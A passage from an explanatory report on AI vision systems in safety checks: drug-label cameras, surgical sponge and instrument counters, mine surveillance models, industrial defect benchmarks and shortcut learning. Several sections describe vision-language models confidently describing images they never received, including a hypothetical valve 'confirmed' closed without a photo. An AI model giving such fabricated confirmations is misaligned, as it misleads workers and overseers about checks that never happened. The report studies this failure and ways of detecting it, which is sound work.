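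A false alarm here means a second look at two labels, a much smaller burden than recalling a healthy woman for a biopsy. With one false alarm every week or two, most clinicians would probably check the labels. However, operating rooms already have many alarms, and clinicians who have never had a true warning from the camera may come to ignore it. They are most likely to do so in an emergency, when swaps are also more likely.

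The Michigan experiments give reason to worry both that people will ignore warnings and that they will obey false ones. When the model rejected the right pill, pharmacists also rejected it in 14% to 19% of cases, compared with about 5% without advice. In a pharmacy, a false rejection means checking or refilling a bottle, but in an operating room it could mean throwing away the right drug while a patient waits for it.

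False alarms also damage trust. Kim and colleagues asked 50 pharmacists to rate their trust in the model from 0 to 100 after each simulated check. Correct advice raised the rating by about two points. When the model challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a pill, the rating fell by 18 points, the largest drop.

That result probably comes from a labelling error. Each pharmacist was meant to see 16 false alarms and five wrong pills that the model approved, so 50 pharmacists should have produced 800 observations of false alarms and at most 250 of wrongly approved pills. The published table lists about 800 for the wrongly approved pills and fewer than 100 for the false alarms. If the two rows were swapped, false alarms of this kind lowered trust by nine points and wrongly approved pills lowered it by 18. Even then, one false alarm cancelled the trust gained from four or five pieces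 of correct advice.

The pharmacists also learned after each check whether the model had been right. A clinician wearing a camera that stays silent when labels match would not get this feedback and would mostly notice the false alarms.

### Sponges, needles and instruments

Surgical teams count sponges, needles and instruments before an operation and again before they close the wound, and the totals should match. Teams still leave an item inside the patient in roughly one in several thousand operations (Stoerzer, Xhemo and colleagues, *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification*, 2026). US hospitals and other providers reported 119 such cases to the Joint Commission, an accreditation body, in 2024, up from 110 in 2023 (AORN, *Retained Surgical Items Reports on the Rise*, 2025).

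Saraf, Cai and Huang (2026), in *Smart Operation Theatre*, cite a study of cases where an item was left inside a patient despite a manual count. In 88% of them, staff had recorded the final count as correct. When a count comes up one sponge short, the team usually searches until it finds the sponge. Such a study leaves out these successes, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often counting fails.

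The written step requires only a count. According to Bhyri, Quaranto and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Look Spatial Reasoning for Dense Surgical Instrument Counting*, experienced staff count in a fixed direction so that they don't skip an instrument or count it twice. A nurse handling the items can also separate two sponges that have stuck together, or notice that a clamp has lost its tip. A camera system that only registers the clamp as present would not detect the lost tip, which might be in the patient.

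Saraf and colleagues developed a gauze counter with Singapore General Hospital. Nurses lay each new gauze on an "In" tray and each used one on an "Out" tray, with a camera over both. The software subtracts the second total from the first, and the result should be zero at the end of the operation. Trials in real surgery are under way, but the paper gives no accuracy figures.

Missing a gauze is more dangerous on the In tray than on the Out tray. If the camera misses one on the Out tray, the display shows a gauze still in the patient, and staff search for one that isn't there. If the camera misses one on the In tray, or a nurse never puts it there, the display can reach zero while a gauze is still inside. The more dangerous error may also be the more common one, because the system can't reliably count stacked gauzes, and new gauzes are more likely than used ones to be in a neat stack. Staff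 need to be able to correct the totals by hand, but a hurried team could use this to make the totals agree without finding out why they differed.

The main alternative is a sponge with a radio tag. Each tag has its own number, so a scanner can't count the same sponge twice, whereas a camera can't tell two identical gauzes apart. Halyard Health's *Tally*, a vendor's description of one such product, says that staff can scan hundreds of sponges at once and that the scanner supplements the nurses' count. Saraf and colleagues cite studies in which tagged gauze achieved 100% detection. By their figures, an ordinary gauze costs $0.07, a tag adds $0.50, and a scanner costs about $400.

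The price difference may matter less than it appears. Tags for 100 gauzes would cost $50, about the same as 30 seconds of operating room time, which Bhyri and colleagues put at about $100 a minute. Nurses testing the Singapore system complained that they had to separate the gauzes and lay them out one by one. If this adds more than half a minute to an operation that uses 100 gauzes, the camera's only remaining cost advantage over tags is avoiding the price of the scanner. No study has compared the accuracy of this camera with that of tagged sponges or a manual count.

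Bhyri and colleagues trained a model to count instruments in photographs of tables packed for surgery. On 228 test images, its count was off by an average of 0.88 instruments, compared with 17 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. In one example, GPT-5 counted 84 instruments where there were 57. Newer models may do better.

An average error of 0.88 is still too large for a check meant to catch one missing instrument. The paper also reports a root-mean-square error of 1.27, which gives more weight to large errors. Given both figures, the model must have miscounted at least (0.88/1.27)², or 48%, of the images. The model also counts only ring-shaped handles, so it would miss instruments without them, such as many forceps. The researchers did not measure how accurately nurses count the same tables.

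Stoerzer and colleagues tried an easier task in Hannover, Germany. They showed 22 surgical items to an industrial inspection camera one at a time, clean and dry, and repeated this 100 times. The system had trained on images of the same items. It detected an item 99.1% of the time and named it correctly 92.5% of the time.

For counting, detecting an item matters more than identifying it, since mistaking one pair of forceps for another leaves the total unchanged. But a small chance of missing each item adds up over a tray. The camera failed to register an item 19 times in 100 runs, so as many as 19 of the 100 full counts would have come up short. Every item was present, so the study can't show how often the system would register an absent item, the error that could hide one left in a patient.

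An item's identity generally matters less, but needles are an exception. In 28 of 100 runs, the system mistook a fine suture with one needle for a similar suture with two. If it made this mistake only in the final count, it would add a needle that didn't exist, and the total could look right even if a real needle were missing. Stoerzer and colleagues did not measure the needle count separately and say a future study should.

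### Added check or replacement

| System | Role | Tested in live care? |
|---|---|---|
| Head camera, United States | Added check | No, it analysed recordings |
| Head camera, Uganda | Added check | Yes, but without measuring accuracy |
| Pill model, Michigan | Added check | No, in online simulations |
| Gauze counter, Singapore | Intended to replace manual counting | Trials under way, no accuracy figures |
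| Instrument counter by Bhyri and colleagues | Intended to automate manual counting | No, on photographs |
| Industrial camera, Hannover | Added check | No, on single items |

None of these systems has evidence from live care that would justify removing a human check. The case for adding a camera check alongside the human ones is stronger, partly because its result need not depend on the first checker's conclusion. In the children's hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, only 1% of the double-checks required of nurses were independent.

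An added check saves little labour, however, because the person still has to do the original one. This creates a temptation to cut back the human check once the camera seems reliable. Nicholas Cordella, a doctor at Boston University, told NBC DFW that clinicians might come to rely on the camera too much and neglect their own checks. The camera would then have replaced the human check without anyone deciding that it should.

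Patients would not always be less safe if clinicians stopped reading labels. Suppose a clinician reading labels misses 20% of vial swaps, the camera misses 0.4%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.08%. If the clinician stops reading labels, the miss rate rises fivefold to 0.4%, still far below 20%. The danger is greatest when the camera cannot check a drug because its battery is flat, a hand covers the vial or the model was not trained on that drug. Staff need to know when the device has not checked a drug, as with the mammograms in Aberdeen that never reached the model.

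A camera could also displace the X-ray that backs up surgical counts. Ito, Ishimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Efforts to prevent surgical sponge retention*, describe the standard method as a count plus an X-ray that people examine for anything left behind. *Integrated design of an intelligent surgical gauze counting solution with commercialization potential*, which describes a closely related gauze counter, presents an end to reliance on X-rays as one of the counter's benefits. But an X-ray can reveal a marked gauze that never passed under the camera. If a hospital replaced both the manual count and the X-ray with the counter, it would have no other routine way to find that gauze before the patient left the operating room.

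## Vision-language models as safety inspectors

A pill checker or a gauze counter recognises only the kinds of item in its training images. Many safety rules have no such images. A mine may forbid climbing over railings, but is unlikely to have thousands of labelled pictures of people doing it. With a vision-language model, a user can give the rule in words instead.

*MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes using a vision-language model to check surveillance video from mines for safety violations. The prompt, which is the text sent to the model, lists 40 safety rules, chosen mainly from a Chinese national standard. The model also receives three video frames, taken one second apart so that it can detect movement. It describes the scene, checks the rules one by one and names any that a worker is breaking. A user can add a rule by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas a fixed-category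 classifier would need new labelled images and more training.

The answers a model may give also matter. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) lets it answer that the worker or site complies with the rule, that they violate it, or that the rule does not apply. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) has a model mark each worker's helmet, vest and gloves as present, absent or unclear. A model that can answer only yes or no has to give a verdict even when a pillar hides the worker's head. If it can answer "unclear", the procedure can send that image to a person, as a vial factory does with its grey channel.

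General models do not yet apply such rules reliably without further training. Wu and colleagues had one draft assessments of mine footage. Four safety experts checked the drafts and had to correct 31% of them. In one, the model mistook a worker who was smoking for one using a phone.

### Four months in an underground mine

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) reports a four-month trial of a second version on ten cameras in a working underground mine. A simpler program first discards any video in which it detects no people. To keep up with ten feeds, the vision-language model then returns only a code for one of 35 rules or for "no violation", without writing out its reasoning. This takes less than half a second instead of four to six seconds, but in tests on four models it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

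A person confirms every result before it goes on record. When the model is confident, the reviewer gets one suggestion to accept or reject, and when it is uncertain, the reviewer gets three. On a test set of 862 events, the model's first choice was right in 602, and reviewing the three suggestions recovered another 247. Together these make up 98% of the events, presumably assuming that reviewers always pick the right suggestion.

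In the mine, the model found 89 confirmed violations and the site's inspectors found 32, which gives the paper's headline figure of 2.78 times as many. Both found 25 of these, the model alone found 64, and the inspectors alone found seven.

The inspectors were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Two of them took turns watching all ten feeds in 12-hour shifts, far beyond the recommended two hours of continuous inspection, and nobody watched for six hours each night. If violations were spread evenly over the day, about 67 of the 89 violations the model found occurred while an inspector was on duty, which is 2.1 times as many as the inspectors found. The trial therefore shows that the model catches more violations than a tired inspector watching ten feeds, but it did not compare the model with an inspector who walks through the mine.

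Nobody counted the violations that both the model and the inspectors missed, because that would have meant reviewing four months of video. The number can be roughly estimated from the overlap in what they found. The model caught 25 of the 32 violations that inspectors found, or 78%. If it caught the same share of all violations, there were about 114, of which both missed about 18. The true number missed by both is probably higher, since glare, distance and obstructions can hide the same event from a person and a model.

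The paper also doesn't report how many of the model's flags the reviewers rejected. On the test set, the model correctly passed only 55 of the 130 events without a violation, a specificity of 42%. Even so, 88% of its flags were correct, because violations made up 85% of the test set. Violations are rare in a mine, so a far larger share of the flags would be false there unless ordinary footage is much easier to judge than the test events. Further training before the trial may also have reduced false flags.

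That training weakens the case for using such a model where no labelled examples exist. Wu and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 labelled events, then added 2,000 corrected examples from the mine. Before those additions, it identified the exact rule in 75% of violations in the test set. General models that received the rules but no such training did so in 57% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 32% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 25% (GPT-5.2).

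### A model that answered yes to everything

In *InspectVLM*, Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025) trained a small vision-language model on about 292,000 drone images of wind turbines, solar farms and roofs, hoping it could replace several specialised models. The table compares the models' sensitivities.

| Task | Specialised model | InspectVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Flag an image that contains a defect | 59.3% | 89.5% |
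| Locate fine cracks in turbine surfaces | 43.7% | 19.8% |
| Locate solar panels in regular rows | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Locate scattered equipment on roofs | 73.9% | 48.5% |

InspectVLM was good at judging whole images and finding objects laid out in a predictable pattern, but bad at picking out small or irregularly placed details, a task many safety checks require.

When Wallace and colleagues used the same wording to ask about defects throughout training, the model also answered "yes" to every image from the fourth pass through the training data onwards. The sensitivity of 89.5% must come from a version without this fault, because a model that always answers "yes" would have a sensitivity of 100%.

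A model that always answers yes to "Is there a defect?" would flag every blade, and staff would notice within an hour. If the question were "Is the blade sound?", the same model would pass every blade, and staff might not notice until one broke.

Wallace and colleagues recommend varying the wording in training and warn that a model trained on one phrasing may fail when someone changes it slightly, but they did not measure that effect. Sriram and colleagues report that a model's flags became 12% more precise when they gave it detailed back stories as a site inspector and a senior safety officer in a three-stage prompt. The three of them based this figure on their own informal review of 12 videos. If wording matters this much, a site should repeat its tests whenever someone edits the prompt.

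### Scores on industrial images

InspectVLM is tiny by current standards, so its failures do not show how leading models perform. *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 1,250 images from inspection robots in tunnels, power facilities, metal works, petrochemical plants and coal conveyors. The models had to describe each scene and assign a safety level. About 80% of the images were normal, so a program that called every image normal would have scored about 80% while missing every abnormal one.

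GPT-5.2 raised false alarms on more than 30% of the normal images. More than half of its alarms were false, even if it caught all 251 abnormal images. Other models missed obvious violations, such as a worker without a helmet or gloves. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering was about eight percentage points more accurate than the version that does not.

Some errors came from misidentifying the setting rather than the hazard. In the benchmark, smoking is in the most serious category at a petrochemical plant and in the least serious in a tunnel. GLM-4.6 sometimes mistook coal-handling sites for oil and chemical plants and applied the wrong standard. Operators can avoid this error by stating in the prompt where the camera is.

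Newer models score higher on a different test. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) asks 1,000 questions about industrial scenes, 74 of them about compliance with safety rules.

| Model | Compliance questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82.4% | 74.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 70.7% |
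| Qwen3.6 27B | 47.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, as released | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, after safety training | 95.9% | 89.0% |

The test had only 74 compliance questions, and each of the top three scores is one question away from the next. The last two rows are more informative, since they show that training on safety examples took a small model from near the bottom to level with the best general ones, much as it did in the mine. Rankings also vary between tests. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested slightly older models and found that Gemini models caught the largest share of violations in all four areas, including food and construction safety.

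*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a task closer to a visual check. Each model was given a written requirement and a computer-generated photo, and asked whether the photo was adequate proof that someone had done the work. One requirement asks for a close-up that shows the bolt and metal flashing of a solar panel mount. The best models did about as well as a single human rater, but the raters often disagreed with each other. People can reasonably disagree about whether a photo meets a requirement that uses a phrase such as "arm's length", and no model can remove that ambiguity.

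Most of the wrong rejections that Perrault and colleagues could trace came from the models misreading the image rather than the rule, so a better-written rule would not fix them. The models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning, then correctly applied the rule against leaning tapes. They read printed text well but were weak at reading measurements and at judging small parts, such as whether a bolt was there.

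### Confident answers about missing images

A high benchmark score does not prove that a model used the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, but supplied no images and did not mention in the prompt that they were missing. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and circuit diagrams.

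On average, the models confidently described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it was given.

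The common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made the results worse, with most models describing missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer chat apps reported that the image was missing more often than the programming interfaces did, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Automated safety systems normally use the programming interfaces, and their prompts may well refer to "the attached photo".

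Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The table is calculated from the exact counts the paper gives for three models on three of the benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them.

| | Microscopy (MicroVQA) | Medicine (MedXpertQA) | Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) |
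|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44%, 62% | 44%, 66% | 48%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 64% | 49%, 66% | 50%, 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32%, 69% | 38%, 78% | 45%, 81% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 25% |

By these counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept nearly three-quarters of its accuracy without images, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half. Some of that remaining accuracy is luck, since random guessing gets a fifth or a quarter of the answers right. Still, all three models did much better than chance without images. They did better again with images, so they made some use of them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

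The questions contain many clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Guessing and assuming

To test whether a question needs its image, researchers often remove the image, tell the model it is missing, and ask for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending GPT-5.1 the same question without mentioning that the image was missing. The model was less accurate when told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told in 23, better when told to guess in five, and equally well in two.

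Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess works from the clues in the question and refers to them in its explanation, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there describes a plausible picture and bases its answer on that description. Describing a picture may lead the model to draw on patterns in how people write such questions that it does not use when guessing. They inferred this from the answers and did not observe it inside the model, so the added instruction may have lowered accuracy for some other reason.

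Asking a model to guess without a photo is the wrong safety test. A model may answer "I cannot tell" when told that the photo is missing, yet invent one when nobody tells it, as happens in a real failure.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how developers train these models. Training lowers a penalty, called the loss, for giving low probability to the right answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* measure the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, by this amount:

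H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose a photo always shows whether a bolt is present, so the second term is zero. If half the bolts in the training photos are missing, a model that ignores the photos loses one bit of information per question. If one in 100 is missing, it loses only 0.08 bits, because answering "present" is nearly always right.

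Most safety checks resemble the second case, where a model that always answered "present" would be right 99% of the time and miss every missing bolt. Training on everyday photos therefore does little to teach a model to use the image, though the image matters most in this kind of task. Adding more photos of missing bolts to the training data would help. InspectVLM's constant "yes" is consistent with this explanation, since Wallace and colleagues attribute it partly to an imbalance between the two answers.

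A second cause is that training data normally include no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model has no examples where the right response is to decline.

### "Confirmed" without a photo

Suppose a technician photographs a valve, and the software asks a vision-language model to confirm that the attached photo shows the valve closed. The upload fails, but the model still receives the question. It may reply that the valve is closed and add that the handle is at right angles to the pipe. The procedure then continues, and the log contains a convincing description of a photo the model never received. When a software fault kept mammograms from the model in Aberdeen, that model at least produced no result for them.

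Asadi and colleagues warn about failed uploads, but they did not test questions like this one, so we don't know how often a model would answer "closed". They did ask Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, and overall it named diseases much more often than it reported normal findings. In a factory, a similar bias towards finding problems would cause false alarms, which people would investigate. But a prompt that asks the model to "confirm" something might push it towards agreement instead.

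People also sign for checks they have not made. The log entry looks the same as an honest one, just as records of nurses' double-checks do not show whether the second nurse worked independently. But a person who ticks the box without looking knows it, and may admit it to a colleague or an investigator. A tick also gives no description of the valve, whereas the model's answer includes details that make a reviewer less likely to open the photo.

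Human and automated checks also fail in different patterns. People skip checks when they are rushed or bored, so the skipped checks are scattered across many workers and days. A broken connection affects every check that depends on it until someone repairs it. If the model tends to answer "closed" when no photo arrives, a site could go weeks without a working check while its records showed no problems.

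A vision model is easier to manage than a human inspector in one respect. Before the question goes to the model, simple software can confirm that an image file has arrived, whereas an employer cannot be sure that an inspector looked at the valve.

### Detecting an answer that ignores the image

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this behaviour in the internal computations of two open models. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar wording without it, and as sound if the model declined to answer without it.

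Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict the label from a model's internal numbers. On balanced tests, where guessing would score 50%, they were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier given only the response text scored 65% and 52%. Probes that used the change in the internal numbers when the image was added scored 92% and 77%.

The highest figures are less impressive than they look, because the labels come from comparing responses with and without the image, and these probes compare the same two runs. Some agreement is therefore expected. The labels can also be wrong, since a model that examines a photo of a closed valve and correctly answers "closed" may give the same answer without the photo. It would then be labeled mirage-like even though it used the photo.

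Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally. If they are right, removing giveaway clues from training questions would reduce only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. Most users of commercial models have no access to the internal numbers, so they could not run such probes.

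A check outside the model is more practical. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah et al., 2026) uses a separate image-and-text program to measure how well the image fits the question before the answer is released. Across 14 vision-language models, the check cut mirage rates from 57–75% to 7.5%. It sorted inputs into related, unrelated and blank with 83.5% accuracy.

Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to answer a question only when shown its proper image, and to decline otherwise. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Before training, ten open models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. After training, they gave mirage answers to between 3% and 18%, and none of these were for blank images.

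Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one. In a safety procedure, that could be yesterday's photo of the valve or today's photo of the valve next to it. Training also led the model to decline to judge some proper images, and their share ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model. At a site that takes 1,000 photos a day, people would have to check between 35 and 250 of them.

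Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors by rejecting blank files, exact copies of earlier photos, and photos with an old timestamp or from the wrong camera. A site could also place a card with a new four-digit number beside the valve each day and ask the model to read it, without putting the number in the prompt. The models in RealityBench did best at reading text, and a model without today's photo would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing the number. A correct reading shows that the right photo arrived, but the model could still misjudge the valve.

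To measure how often a model gives false confirmations, the site needs test photos of open valves, mixed with blank and outdated images, much as drug factories run a test kit through their machines before and after each batch. If a model declines all 300 blank images in a test, its false confirmation rate on such images is probably below 1%. The site should repeat the test after every model update, because Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes described images they had not been given more often than older versions did. The experiments with probes and with training models to decline used open models, so they provide no rates for newer commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

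## Unusual and manipulated images

A vision model can receive the right image and still base its judgement on an irrelevant feature. If most of the cracked parts in its training images came from one camera, the model may have learned to recognise the camera rather than the cracks. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that accompanied the defect in training but is not part of it. Such a model does well on test images from the same source but fails when the feature and the defect no longer appear together.

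Researchers look for shortcuts by changing one thing in an image and measuring how a vision model's answer changes. Similar experiments show how poor lighting and deliberate alterations to images affect models' answers.

### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A model trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time for X-rays from these two sources.

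A program could score well at detecting pneumonia just by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining any lungs, had an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a program ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

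A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To find out why, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the cases were split equally, the model did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on those from the original hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the model scored higher on X-rays from the original hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

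Surgical ink had a similar effect on a skin cancer model. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a model already approved as a medical device in Europe. Ink markings raised its melanoma scores for harmless moles, which caused more false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019). Doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink probably accompanied melanoma in the training images. If the model learned to rely on ink, it could also miss melanomas that are unmarked.

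### Shortcuts in current medical models

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that relies on drains to detect a collapsed lung will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who are not. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 compared with 0.812.

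That gap is uncertain because the drain labels are unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays and found that three labelled "no drain" did show one. Of the 2,665 collapsed lungs in the test, 63% already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflects the patients who least need a model to detect the collapse.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models for shortcuts by using an image generator to add a single disease to real X-rays that had shown none. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. Every model also gave the edited X-rays higher scores than the originals for diseases that had not been added. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

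Some of these increases may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else. That can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. If any flag sends an X-ray to a radiologist, confusing one disease with another does little harm. The greater danger is that a disease appears without the conditions that usually accompany it, because a model that relies on them may score it too low.

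The main defence against shortcuts is wider training data, in which the defect appears without the feature that usually accompanies it. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on NIH X-rays together with edited copies. The table compares its AUC on X-rays from a Spanish hospital with that of two other models.

| Finding | NIH X-rays only | NIH X-rays and edited copies | X-rays from many sources |
|---|---|---|---|
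| Hernia | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.958 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.882 |
| Pneumonia | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| Lung mass | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

The edited copies improved detection of five of the six findings, but only hernia detection improved much. The model trained on many sources did even better on most findings, though its training data may have included X-rays from the same Spanish hospital.

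Each edited copy added a single disease, so the model tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present. A hospital that tested only for the original shortcut would not notice this new problem.

Removing a shortcut by hand is easier but crude. Photographs of skin lesions often include a ruler, usually in the top-right corner, so *CAMEO* (2026) describes a method that ignores the top-right 12% of each image when locating the lesion. The method would also ignore any part of a lesion in that corner, and it deals with only one known shortcut. *CAMEO* cites an earlier finding that skin cancer classifiers stayed accurate even after researchers had removed the lesion from the image, which suggests that hair, ink and frame borders can also serve as shortcuts. In the extreme case, a model can respond without any image, like the vision-language models that described photos they had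 never received.

### Changed lighting in factories

Factories rarely have photographs of every possible defect, so many inspection models train only on images of sound products. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides each training image into small patches, uses a general image model to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and stores a selection of these lists. During inspection, it measures how far each new patch's list is from the closest stored lists and flags the patch if the distance exceeds a threshold. A new lamp can increase this distance for every patch, even if the product is sound.

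*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including vials, cans, fabric and rice, for testing how vision models handle changes in lighting. Researchers train models on images taken under one kind of lighting, then test them on one set with the same lighting and another that mixes familiar and new lighting.

The table gives results from Roming and colleagues and from *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the images. MSFlow and EfficientAD are older methods, and ISVL won the competition. The score measures how closely a method's outline of a defect matches the true outline, and 100% is a perfect match.

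| Method | Usual lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The scores of newer methods fall much less when the lighting changes. This is probably partly because their developers varied the brightness of the training images (Roming and colleagues did so by up to 20% in either direction). But the developers also used better image models, so the scores don't show how much the varied brightness helped. The table also somewhat understates the fall under new lighting alone, because between a sixth and a quarter of the mixed images probably have the usual lighting.

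The method can lose points for badly outlining a scratch that it has found, so an average score of 57% does not mean that it misses 43% of defective products. But SuperADD failed almost completely on cans, scoring 11.6% under the usual lighting and 0.4% under mixed lighting. Roming and colleagues say some defects on the cans are barely visible to the human eye. A person looking at the same photographs might do no better, but an inspector holding the can could tilt it until a scratch caught the light.

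The choice of model also depends on how the factory will use it. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of another method on the same products. Under one lighting change, the first version lost 5.1 points in telling defective products from sound ones, and the second lost only 1.7. But the second lost 9.3 points in locating the defects, compared with 4.3 for the first. A factory that only needs to reject bad products would prefer the second version, while one whose staff check the area marked by the model might prefer the first.

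### Real production lines

Detectors with nearly perfect scores on older laboratory images do much worse on a real production line. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested eight detectors on a product with more than 20 kinds of real defect. When each detector's threshold was set so that it missed 2% of defective parts, none passed more than 28% of the good parts, so a factory using one would have had to re-inspect at least 72% of its good parts.

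Low image resolution was part of the problem. When Baitieva and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, the PatchCore detector passed an average of 60% of good parts across three collections of products, up from 41%. Some other detectors got worse at the higher resolution.

The researchers also tested photographs of aircraft engine blades taken with a different background, lighting or camera angle. The AUC fell by 2 to 17 percentage points, depending on the detector. Simulated blur, noise and shadows in images of other products lowered it by 17 to 42 points. The figures aren't directly comparable because the products differ, but a factory can't assume that a detector that handles simulated changes will also handle real ones. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) gives the same warning and makes no claim about how its own method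 handles real changes.

General models can fail on kinds of images that are new to them. Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, tested several on ultrasonic images of electronic parts from Bosch, where the defects are cracks, gaps and separated layers. Models that could accurately outline a cat in a photograph found almost none of these defects. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised some, but too few for use in a factory, even when engineers described the defects in the prompt. A small classifier trained on the factory's own images did much better, so the images contained the necessary information. Newer general models may have improved, but a factory would need to test them on its own images to find out.

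### People and models on the same images

People used to be far better than models at recognising objects in distorted pictures, but *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best models now match or slightly outperform them. On pictures of everyday objects partly covered by stickers or shapes, the best model did far better than the best person. These tests did not involve defects, so they don't show how a trained inspector would compare with a model on a blurred picture of a vial.

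People may be better at noticing that something is wrong with the picture itself. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people and a set of vision-language models tried to name the distortion in an image. The people recognised excessive smoothing 83% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for the models. But the samples were small, and the people were not reliable either. They identified all seven examples of one kind of blur but only six of 16 examples of white noise.

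The ability to notice a problem matters in a safety procedure because an inspector who sees a dirty lens can wipe it, even if the written procedure doesn't mention the lens.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

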